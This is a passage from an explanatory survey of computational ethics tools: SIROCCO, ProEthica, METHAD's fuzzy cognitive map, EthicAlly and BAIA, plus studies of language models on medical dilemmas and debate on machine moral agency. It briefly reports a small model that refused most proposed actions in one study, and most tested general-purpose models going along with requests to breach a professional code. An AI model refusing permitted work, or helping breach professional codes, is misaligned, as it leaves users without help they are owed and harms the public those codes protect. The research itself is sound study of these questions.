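Five ethicists graded the program's work from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. In the first experiment, they read 20 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases, mixed with two that a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written. They knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which. In the second experiment, they graded five comparisons as a set, each between Victor's case and another.

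| Average grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, two pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, Victor's case and five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's 20 texts scored better than the weaker of the two human texts on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's, and conceded that two human texts were too few to judge the program against people properly. The people and the program had also worked on different pairs. Strong himself was one of the five graders, and he was perhaps more receptive to the approach than most ethicists would be.

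The graders' criticisms are more informative than the averages. Several objected that the program never generated hypotheticals, such as how Victor's duty would change if the stakes for the client were higher. They also distrusted some of the abstract matches, and one questioned the program's grouping of professional status with financial gain as "producing benefit". Any tool that looks for similar cases has this problem, because almost any two cases are alike if they are described abstractly enough.

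### SIROCCO

An engineer with a problem does not usually have a second case ready for comparison. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes), was meant to find one. McLaren and Ashley (1999) present it in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* as an aid to engineers and students analysing new cases.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the user describes the new case in a restricted vocabulary called Ethics Transcription Language. The program searches a collection of NSPE cases, stored in an extended version of the same language, and returns provisions of the code and past cases that may apply. The vocabulary has to be small enough for the program to match cases, but rich enough to cover a wide range of situations. Because two people can describe the same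 incident differently, McLaren and Ashley built a web tool that helped people enter cases consistently, and tested how much small changes in a description affected the first stage of the search.

SIROCCO implements extensional definition by using information about how the board applied each principle in the past, as well as the facts of the cases. For example, an opinion might cite the safety provision because an engineer knew of a fault in a block of flats and the owner refused to repair it. A new case about a dam may have little else in common with that one, but if the engineer knows of a fault and the owner refuses to act, the same provision probably applies. McLaren and Ashley found that SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately than competing methods that lacked such information. It still did less well than an ethics board with the same task.

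### Should the program go on to a verdict?

McLaren left verdicts out on purpose. His chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) explains why ethics is difficult for a computer. Ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and each theory needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a program can use it. The beliefs people bring to ethical decisions are varied, poorly understood and often connected with religion. For these reasons, McLaren regarded ethical problems as ill-defined. He meant SIROCCO to supply the basic information a person could use to answer an ethical question and argue for the answer.

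The Andersons reply that even if ethics as a whole is ill-defined, a small part of it may not be, so a program may be able to learn a definite rule in a sufficiently narrow domain. They add that a verdict consistent with earlier decisions is worth having, since people who seek ethical advice usually want to know what to do.

A verdict saves time. A nurse at the bedside can act on "try again", whereas an engineer given five board opinions needs an evening to read them. Anyone can also inspect a rule by working through all 18 versions of the refusal dilemma and seeing what MedEthEx advises in each. Nobody can check a collection of precedents as thoroughly, and a practitioner who has already decided what to do may pick the precedent that supports that decision. The Andersons made the same complaint about Ross's reliance on intuition.

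MedEthEx reduces each case to three scores for each action. A patient who refuses chemotherapy because he denies that he has cancer could have the same scores as one who is terrified of the treatment after watching his wife suffer through it. A past case retains such details, so a reader may notice one that matters. Truth-Teller can also report that two dilemmas are not comparable, whereas MedEthEx gives a verdict on every combination of answers, however little the patient resembles the four in its training cases.

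The two kinds of tool also fail in different ways. An engineer can usually spot an irrelevant opinion by reading it, but a mistaken verdict looks just like a sound one. However, if the search misses the most important opinion, the engineer may never find out that it exists.

In practice, the two approaches differ less than the dispute suggests. NSPE opinions include the board's conclusions, so an engineer who finds a very similar case has more or less received a verdict, and GenEth can show the training case behind its advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe several levels of decision support, from summarising the available data, through interpreting it and listing possible actions, to suggesting one. The right level depends on the field. Verdicts are reasonable where cases differ in a few known respects and experts agree on the clear ones. Engineering ethics ranges from unsafe buildings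 to conflicts of interest, so a search for precedents suits it better.

In *Argument Schemes for AI Ethics Education*, Nancy Green and L. Joshua Crotts describe a kind of help that needs neither precedents nor a verdict. An argument scheme is a template for arguing that an action is or is not ethically acceptable. Their healthcare scheme has places for beneficence, non-maleficence, justice, autonomy, privacy and the absence of any hidden motive. In the last place, the user explains how these considerations together support the conclusion, though they may well conflict. In one example, a robot steals insulin from a diabetic woman to save a diabetic man who will die without it. His life and his equal claim to insulin count in favour of the theft, while the possible harm to her and her right to decide count against it. The user can conclude that an action is acceptable "to some degree". Green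 and Crotts suggest that a rule like the one MedEthEx learned could fill the last place.

The schemes are for computing students studying the ethics of machines. Five undergraduates tried a different scheme, about the use of force, in a diagramming tool called AIED. They found it easy to use and thought it would help with learning ethics. A nurse could fill in the healthcare scheme for a patient who refuses treatment. She would then have to give reasons for the decision, but the scheme would not help her tell good reasons from bad ones.

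### ProEthica

SIROCCO depended on people to translate every case into its special language. A large language model can now do much of that work. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University have built ProEthica, which turns ordinary case reports into structured records and compares them with past NSPE cases. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes the system as a tool for professional ethics committees and says it builds on McLaren's approach.

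ProEthica breaks each case into nine kinds of component. Roles, such as engineer or client, give rise to abstract principles, which lead to concrete obligations. States are the circumstances, and resources are the available knowledge. Events lead professionals to take actions, while capabilities and constraints keep those actions in line with professional standards. The language model extracts the components in three passes, each building on the one before.

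The paper's worked example is NSPE Case 24-2, on the use of AI in engineering practice. ProEthica extracted these entries from it:

| Pass | Component | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| | States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| | Resources | 29 | Provision II.1.a of the NSPE code |
| Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify designs that AI has generated |
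| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Time | Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | The engineer uses AI without verification |

The last pass also produced 12 time relations, such as the request coming before the decision, and six causal chains. One chain links the engineer's lack of competence to the breach of an obligation.

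ProEthica keeps its extractions consistent by using an ontology, which in computing is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. It gives the language model the ontology's definitions, and the model's output has to match them. Otherwise the model might record one duty as "check the software's output" in one case and "validate automated designs" in another, and a later search could fail to link the two cases. If the model finds something the ontology doesn't cover, it can propose a new class of entry, which a person must approve.

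Language models sometimes invent material and give inconsistent answers, so Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, proposed checking their output against professional norms and a pattern of legal reasoning (facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusion). Some such control seems necessary, since most of the general-purpose language models tested in *TenetBench* (2026) usually went along with requests to breach a professional code.

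A person reviews the results after each pass. In Case 24-2 the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. To make these few changes, the user had to look through 133 entries (the paper's text gives the total as 134). ProEthica users therefore check the encoding of a case instead of producing it themselves, and a tired reviewer could easily approve a plausible mistake.

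ProEthica then analysed the case. It found two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work. It listed six actions the engineer took and five alternatives, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Finally, it presented the case as an interactive timeline, with the points where someone had to decide, links to the code, and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

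The program goes further than McLaren's in one respect. It classified Case 24-2 as a "competence boundary violation", which is close to a verdict, and Rauch and Weber want it to help committees determine whether a professional acted ethically. Rauch had insisted that the system should assist human judgement, not replace it. The two aims are compatible as long as the committee treats the label as a suggestion. However, Case 24-2 is a weak test of how good such labels are, because the board had already decided it and the published opinion includes the analysis and conclusions, whereas a committee with a fresh complaint would have only the facts.

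### Testing the search

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested how well ProEthica finds precedents, using 119 NSPE cases and treating the precedents cited by the board as the correct answers. ProEthica's structured methods found those precedents at three to eight times the rate of random selection.

They also did better than a more common kind of search, which converts whole sections of text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for sections with similar numbers. This search can find similar opinions but cannot show how they are similar. ProEthica makes a separate embedding for each component, so a user can trace a match to the entries that produced it. A committee considering Case 24-2 could search for cases in which engineers had certified work beyond their competence, whether or not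 they had used AI.

The usefulness of a program that does three to eight times as well as chance depends on how often chance succeeds. Suppose that an opinion cites one earlier case and the program lists ten of the other 118 cases. A random list would include the cited case about 8% of the time. A program that did three times as well would find it 25% of the time, and one that did eight times as well would find it 68% of the time. An engineer could make good use of the second program but would be unwise to rely on the first.

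The board's citations are a sensible standard for a search tool because they record what experts treated as relevant, but they are a poor standard of ethical quality. The board may have overlooked a better precedent, and a program that found it would get no credit. The board may also have cited a case only to explain why the present one was different. Lucas and Comstock's objection to learning from experts also applies here, because an old opinion may be wrong and a program that retrieves it passes the error on. Precedents still have one advantage over a bare verdict, since the engineer can read the board's reasoning and reject it.

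A second study, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026), looked at potential users. ProEthica presents each case in five linked views, and evaluators with engineering training judged all five helpful for analysing cases. But people can find a tool helpful without reasoning better. A stricter test would give the same undecided case to two committees, one with ProEthica and one with only the code and the archive, and compare their conclusions. Somebody would then have to judge which conclusion was sounder, and McLaren's doubts about ethical verdicts would apply to that judgement too.

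## How do trained networks and language models weigh moral principles?

MedEthEx covers only one of the many dilemmas that a hospital ethics committee faces. Others involve parents who want doctors to stop a child's chemotherapy, families who insist on treatment that cannot work, and unconscious patients whose written instructions don't quite fit the situation. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* how they built METHAD to advise on this wider range. Like MedEthEx, METHAD learns from cases that ethicists have judged, but it learns a network of weighted links and gives its advice as a number.

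Meier and colleagues first had to choose a moral theory. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether consequences, duties or good character should come first, and the team did not expect them to agree. They also thought that none of these theories alone is enough for a doctor to decide what to do about a particular patient. Clinical ethicists had already turned to more practical approaches, including casuistry, narrative ethics (which starts from the patient's own story) and principlism. The team chose principlism because the same few considerations come up in nearly every type of case, so a programmer can turn them into a fixed list of inputs.

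Like MedEthEx, METHAD leaves out justice. Libertarians, egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about how to share medical resources fairly, and health systems differ accordingly. The British health service tries to get as much health as it can for its money, while the American system has traditionally left people to arrange their own protection. Giving justice a numerical value would have built one of these views into the advice. METHAD's advice therefore covers only what is right for the individual patient, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

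### What the doctor enters

METHAD takes up to 20 values, which the doctor can enter alone or with the patient. The first questions cover the patient's present health, and the next cover beneficence. For these, the doctor estimates how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each effect is, and what would happen without treatment. A slider records whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life, because only some patients would accept a worse life in return for a longer one, as dialysis often requires. The questions on non-maleficence cover possible losses in the same way and include one about the patient's willingness to take the risk.

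Autonomy needs more questions, because many patients cannot speak for themselves. The doctor rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent, and enters whether the patient is an adult. (Doctors usually make a yes-or-no judgement about capacity, so the two middle ratings are an experiment.) If capacity is impaired, the doctor enters whether there is an advance directive, meaning instructions the patient wrote while still able to decide, and how well it fits the present decision. Failing that, the doctor tells METHAD how well a surrogate, usually a relative, knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, the advice is supposed to depend on benefit and harm alone.

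### From the answers to a number

METHAD's network is a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of causes and effects that a computer can run. It has 21 nodes joined by 54 arrows. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity, and others for principles, such as autonomy. Each arrow has a weight, which is positive if more of one thing leads to more of the other and negative if it leads to less.

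The program updates the map in steps. At each step, a node takes the value of every node with an arrow pointing to it, multiplies each value by the weight of its arrow, and adds up the results. An S-shaped curve then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, if *A*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of node *i* at step *t*, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from node *j* to node *i*, then

*A*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *A*ⱼ(*t*) )

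The curve is often *f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ*x*)), where λ sets its steepness. The program repeats the step until the values stop changing. The output node's final value is the advice, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

In one published example, a competent patient refuses a treatment that would save his life. METHAD's output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is enormous and the risks are small. It then falls as the effect of the patient's full capacity reaches it, and settles on advice not to treat.

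A far smaller map, with invented weights, behaves in the same way. It has two inputs on a scale from −1 to 1, and in this case both are 1: the benefit is very large and the patient is fully capable. The arrows are:

- from benefit to beneficence, 0.8
- from capacity to autonomy, 0.8
- from autonomy to "follow the refusal", 0.8
- from beneficence to "treat", 0.7
- from "follow the refusal" to "treat", −1

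With λ = 5 and every node except the inputs starting at 0, the values are:

| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow the refusal | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

At step 2, the total for "treat" is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, which the curve turns into 0.72. At step 3, the total is 0.69 − 0.98 = −0.29, which becomes 0.19, and after that nothing changes. The output rises before it falls because the benefit reaches it through two arrows and the patient's capacity through three, so only the final value counts as advice. If the patient has no capacity (−1), the same map settles at 0.70, which favours treatment.

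### Training and results

A program that detects tumours can learn from images that pathologists have labelled, but ethics has few answers that everyone would call correct. Meier and colleagues considered three sources of training data and chose cases of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees. They rejected court judgments because courts also consider matters unrelated to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey question cannot hold enough detail about a patient. They took 69 cases from published collections, partly to avoid copying the habits of their own hospital. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a committee would most likely reach.

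The team used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution, to find the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and tries each set on the training cases. It then combines the sets that come closest to the ethicists' answers to produce the next generation, with an occasional random change, and repeats this until the results stop improving. The team also added copies of cases with a single value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered.

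For the test, the team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tried it on the remaining third. They did this with three different splits, training ten networks on each. An output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not. The second figure varied a good deal by type of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
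|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so METHAD was of little use on futile treatment. Three mental health cases are too few to support firm conclusions. Overall, METHAD contradicted the ethicists on one in four unseen cases, and it did worst on some of the questions over which families and doctors disagree most bitterly.

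At first, METHAD recommended treating competent patients against their will. In cases like the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, its output was between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that had large benefits and few risks, so the network had learned to recommend such treatments. The team fixed this by adding more case variations in which the patient's autonomy decides the matter.

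MedEthEx avoided this mistake after training on a single antibiotic case, because its rule has to fit every training case, however unusual. METHAD's weights are chosen to come close to the right answers across all the cases, so it can do well on average while getting a rare type of case badly wrong. That is a serious weakness in ethics, where the exceptional patient may be the one whose rights most need protecting. People also noticed the error only because they already knew the right answer.

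### The critics and the reply

More than 20 authors and teams have commented on METHAD, several of them in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which published the original article. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue that METHAD is biased towards treatment. Two of its three principles concern good and bad outcomes, so it in effect counts outcomes twice, and it leaves out fairness. They also object that METHAD's scale has no neutral point. Their own model rates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately from −2 to +2, and a zero means that information is missing.

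The direction of METHAD's early mistakes supports the charge of bias. The complaint about the scale is less convincing as it stands, because a doctor sees the number and can treat 0.52 as borderline. But 0.52 might mean either that strong reasons on each side nearly cancel out or that the doctor knew very little about the patient, and these call for different responses.

Coin and Dubljević also point out that many of the inputs are subjective, so two doctors could get different advice about the same patient. For example, Meier and colleagues acknowledge that people who have never had a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. If a doctor who makes this mistake fills in the form without asking the patient, the mistake affects the result, which still looks precise because it is a decimal.

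Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a tool of this kind has to improve both the accuracy and the transparency of decisions, and they doubt that METHAD can improve accuracy. A program that looks for lung cancer can outdo radiologists because some of its training scans come from patients whose cancer the radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. In ethics no later test shows that a committee was wrong, so a program that learns from committees can at best match them. METHAD's training cases were also fairly easy. The paper contrasts them with the case of Charlie Gard, where the question was whether to put a child through months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. The balance of principles that is right in easy cases may not be right in a case like his.

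They are more hopeful about transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where those intuitions come from. A committee that rejects METHAD's advice because the advice gives beneficence too little weight at least knows what it disagrees with, and can explain this to the patient.

This is an advantage, though the map is hard to interpret. MedEthEx's dilemma has just 18 versions to check, whereas twenty questions with two possible answers each would give more than a million combinations, and METHAD allows more than two answers to many of its questions. It is hard to learn much from the weight on one arrow, because its effect depends on the values of the other nodes. A committee could more easily change one answer at a time and see how much the output changes.

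METHAD's omission of justice drew the sharpest criticism. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue that any such algorithm is unethical without justice, because social and economic inequality affects who gets critical care in the first place. They work on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data, and they value it because every applicant gets the same review against the same written terms. METHAD's developers left justice out because they would have had to choose between rival theories of fair distribution, and these critics don't say how they should have chosen. In another commentary, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called METHAD "a classic example of technical sweetness", a tool built without enough thought about what good it would do.

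Later in 2022 the METHAD team published a reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* Its abstract on PhilArchive separates criticism of how they developed METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. On the broader question, the original article had proposed METHAD for teaching and for informal guidance on cases too minor to go to a committee, and had ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. Lukas Meier, the lead author, has since written that clinical use would require a rate of agreement with ethicists much higher than 75%.

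### Is a language model an explicit ethical agent?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. A nurse can describe a patient's refusal in a few sentences, and the model will usually name the principles involved, explain how each applies, and suggest what to do, without anyone having to convert the case into scores.

Such a program appears to meet the test for an explicit ethical agent, since it applies moral considerations to a case. Moor expressly allowed that a machine might get its ethics from a trained neural network. But the considerations the program names may not be the ones that determine its advice. In MedEthEx, the autonomy score is part of the calculation, whereas a language model might produce the word "autonomy" because discussions of refused treatment usually contain it, and reach its recommendation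 in some other way. Unlike Robohub's "ethical zombie" robot, which could not justify its choices, a language model can always offer a justification, but nobody can be sure that this is why it gave the advice.

A practitioner can test this to some extent by changing the facts. If the advice changes when the patient becomes confused, but not when only the patient's name or favourite football team changes, the patient's capacity is affecting the answer, however the model works internally. This method fits Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' definition of an explicit ethical agent, which relies on behaviour. By their standard, a language model is a better candidate than MedEthEx because nobody can guarantee what the language model will recommend.

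A language model that passes such tests can reasonably be called an explicit ethical agent. Its considerations are visible, but unlike MedEthEx, it has no rule that a hospital could read in advance to learn how much harm outweighs a doubtful refusal of treatment.

*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with chatbots. METHAD needs its 20 values and returns only a decimal, while a chatbot takes an ordinary description and replies with reasons. People assigned the meanings of METHAD's nodes, so an ethicist can check whether the weights look sensible. A chatbot's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and it sometimes makes things up. Meier thinks the ideal tool would give a definite numerical judgement and justify it in words.

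Meier's evidence about chatbots comes from one case that Rahimzadeh and other colleagues put to ChatGPT in 2023. A woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean section, although a complication puts her and the baby at risk. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. By Meier's account, it handled beneficence and justice well but repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also treated overriding her to protect her as equivalent to overriding her to protect the baby. That difference is central to the dilemma, because a competent adult may refuse treatment when the consequences fall only on herself. METHAD also had difficulty with cases in which a competent patient refused treatment.

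One conversation with a 2023 model is weak evidence about language models in general, and Meier accepts that later models may do better. Whether a chatbot takes a position also depends on how the user asks. Meier says that chatbots often avoid taking one, as ChatGPT did in the caesarean case, whereas METHAD always gives a definite recommendation. But when researchers in a more recent study told five language models to answer yes or no to medical dilemmas, the models gave a clear answer 897 times out of 900.

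### EthicAlly and BAIA

EthicAlly applies a language model to research ethics. Austrian law requires biomedical researchers to submit studies on people to an ethics committee, but it does not require this of social scientists, many of whom have little training in ethics or no committee to turn to. Steph Grohmann, who chairs the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, built the tool to help them. Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, says that it prepares researchers for a committee and does not replace one.

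The researcher chooses a field and a country and pastes in a proposal. EthicAlly sends these, with a long set of instructions, to Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. Within about a minute, EthicAlly returns a report listing possible problems and remedies, with a risk score from 1 to 5. The instructions name some principles that every proposal must satisfy, including informed consent, confidentiality and avoiding harm. Others, such as cultural sensitivity or care for people who have been through trauma, apply only where relevant. Grohmann published the first version of these instructions and described the later changes, so a researcher can see roughly which standards EthicAlly applies, but not how the model balances them against each other.

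Unusually, Claude wrote the first draft of the instructions, because Grohmann guessed that the model could best identify what information it would need. Grohmann later revised the text, for instance to refer to the Nuremberg Code. That guess may be right, but the trial did not compare the result with instructions written by a person.

The trial used 25 invented proposals, which ChatGPT-4o wrote from short briefs. Each brief specified an ethical problem to include, and in the worst cases it also asked for the problem to be well hidden. In one proposal, a surgeon plans to interview patients on his own ward about their recovery. The consent procedure looks correct, but the patients depend on him for their care and may not feel free to say no. EthicAlly gave this proposal the highest risk score and advised that someone independent should recruit and interview the patients.

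EthicAlly found the planted problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. The exception was a proposal to use incentives to get homeless people into work, which Grohmann saw as pressure to conform and EthicAlly at first classified as harmless. Grohmann admits that many human reviewers would have agreed with EthicAlly. Ethics professionals Grohmann knew also tried the tool informally, and all of them liked it.

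The result is encouraging, but the trial measured only one kind of error, which is missing a planted problem. The report on the surgeon raised six concerns and listed several missing documents. A program that raises enough concerns will usually include the planted one, and the trial did not count how many of the others were worth a researcher's time. The person who chose the problems also decided whether EthicAlly had found them. Nobody has yet compared its reports with those of a human committee on the same proposals. Grohmann plans to do this if funding is available.

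BAIA, short for Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory, is more ambitious and much less developed. Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, objects that METHAD misses the details of a case and the perspective of the family. BAIA is a plan for a system of language models that would work in four steps:

1. Collect the medical facts and the patient's preferences, along with the stories that relatives and staff tell about the situation.
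2. Look for a similar past case.
3. Draw a "mattering map" of what is most important to the patient and family, and weigh the four principles.
4. Simulate different decisions and estimate how each would turn out.

BAIA could also consult other programs, METHAD among them, and people would oversee the whole process.

The paper discusses two real cases. In one, the family of a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure wanted every possible effort to keep him alive, while his doctor thought this might be futile. In the other, surgeons could separate conjoined twins, but the weaker twin depended on her sister's circulation and would probably die. Dutta Roy explains what BAIA would do with each case, but no working system produced the analysis, and the paper reports no recommendation for either. Its claims that BAIA would reduce clinicians' distress and make decisions more consistent are untested.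 The twins' case also shows how hard it would be to combine such programs, because METHAD's form describes one patient who either has a treatment or doesn't, with no place for a second patient whom the treatment would kill.

In August 2026, Stroud and Sharp still described BAIA as something ethicists might use in future, perhaps for a second opinion (*Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*).

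### Testing language models on clinical cases

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, compared three language models with five doctors at the Mayo Clinic. The doctors, from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, answered yes or no to 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, and their majority answer became the standard. The models were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 and since replaced.

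| Model | Agreed with the doctors at first | After the researchers improved the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 (61%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 (59%) | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 (50%) | 38 of 44 (86%) |

The second column of results is less impressive than it looks because the researchers revised the prompts until the number of disagreements stopped falling, then measured the improvement on the same 44 cases. A fair test would have used new cases. They also used doctors rather than ethicists for comparison, though the doctors agreed well among themselves.

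Rewording a question can reverse a model's answer. In one example, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because the operation was in the girl's best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite the question, which became whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini now answered no, because a parent had to consent. The second answer is right, but the new wording strongly hinted at it, and a doctor who already thinks to ask about consent has little need for the program. METHAD's form has an advantage here because it always includes a question about the patient's age.

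The three models agreed with each other much more than with the doctors. A doctor who gets the same answer from two chatbots may therefore mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research and public health, each asking whether to go ahead with a proposed action. They gave each dilemma to five models three times, with identical wording. Four of the models were leading ones in 2025, and the fifth, Llama-3-8B, is a small model from 2024.

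| Model | "Yes" answers | Same answer all three times | Typical (median) stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 100% | 0.80 |

On average, any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Given how often each answered yes, they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. A doctor who switched from one model to another would therefore have got the opposite advice on roughly one dilemma in five. Part of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, which rejected most of the proposals. The other four answered yes about equally often, though not always to the same cases.

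The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro was typically the most confident, yet it changed its answer on one dilemma in ten when it was given the same wording again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least confident and never changed its answer, though it declined to answer one dilemma. Consistency does not prove quality, as Llama-3-8B's steady refusals suggest.

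Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, so their study cannot show which model gave the best advice. Their dilemmas were also short, typically 18 words before the question, and left out nearly everything a committee would want to know. The models may have disagreed partly because they filled in the missing facts differently. The researchers also repeated each dilemma word for word, so the results probably overstate how stable the advice would be when two nurses describe the same patient differently.

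A third study, *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), used written regulations as its standard. Researchers at Fudan University wrote 986 questions based on 168 articles of China's rules on reproductive ethics and put them to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. All eight did poorly at expressing empathy and at citing the rules behind their answers, and the study concluded that they were not safe to counsel patients on their own. These models were already dated when the study appeared, and newer ones that can look up the regulations may well cite them better. Poor citation matters most to a clinic that has to follow the rules, because a doctor who knows which article an answer relies on can check the advice against it.

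## Is a program that reasons with moral rules a moral agent?

If a doctor gives a nurse bad moral advice, the nurse can ask for the doctor's reasons and the patient can blame the doctor for the result. It is much less clear that anyone can sensibly blame MedEthEx or a chatbot. If such a program were a moral agent, it would have to answer for its advice as the doctor does, and there would be a case for letting it make some decisions itself. Wallace argues that no machine is a moral agent and that more intelligence or independence would not make it one. Floridi and Sanders (2004), the main opponents of this view, argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind.

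### The standard account

Wallace takes the standard account of moral agency from the philosophers Kenneth Einar Himma and Bernard Gert. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma begins with agency in general. People and dogs perform acts, but a tree growing leaves does not. A moral agent is also accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, which requires two further capacities.

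It must choose its acts freely, which means at least that it causes its own behaviour directly. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen what he does next. It must also know right from wrong. Himma breaks this knowledge down into several abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it
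- identifying the facts that make a principle relevant
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases

MedEthEx can only apply its rule. It does this correctly, but the nurse has to notice when the patient is frightened or misinformed.

Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness, although neither explicitly includes it. Praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame, so it makes no sense to hold an unconscious thing accountable, however well it computes. On this view, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious, which Himma leaves open.

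Gert's conditions for moral agency, as Wallace reports them, are modest. A moral agent must believe that people are vulnerable and fallible, that they have limited knowledge, and that others can harm and deceive them. It must also believe that people generally value consciousness, ability, freedom and pleasure, though they may rank these differently. It needs enough intelligence to see that causing pain is normally undesirable and to learn from experience, which a ten-year-old can do. It must also be able to act on its beliefs. Gert's conditions do not require the agent itself to be conscious, so the case for that requirement rests mainly on Himma's argument.

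Wallace adds two requirements. One is the ability to reflect on how one makes decisions and to choose differently as a result. The other is empathy, which Wallace supports with a thought experiment about a highly skilled robot psychiatrist. A human psychiatrist notices the feelings that a patient arouses, and these can reveal a disturbance that the patient's words conceal. The robot has no feelings to notice, so it would probably miss the disturbance. The example gives a good reason to want human psychiatrists, but it shows only that emotion helps with diagnosis. A doctor who lacked this ability would diagnose less well and would still be accountable.

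### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders think that arguments about what counts as an agent go wrong because people do not say which facts about the thing they are considering. They call a chosen set of observable facts a level of abstraction. A buyer, a mechanic and an insurer may all describe the same car, but the buyer asks about previous owners, the mechanic about the engine and the insurer about the price of spare parts. At a given level of abstraction, something is an agent if it has three properties:

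- interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state
- autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes

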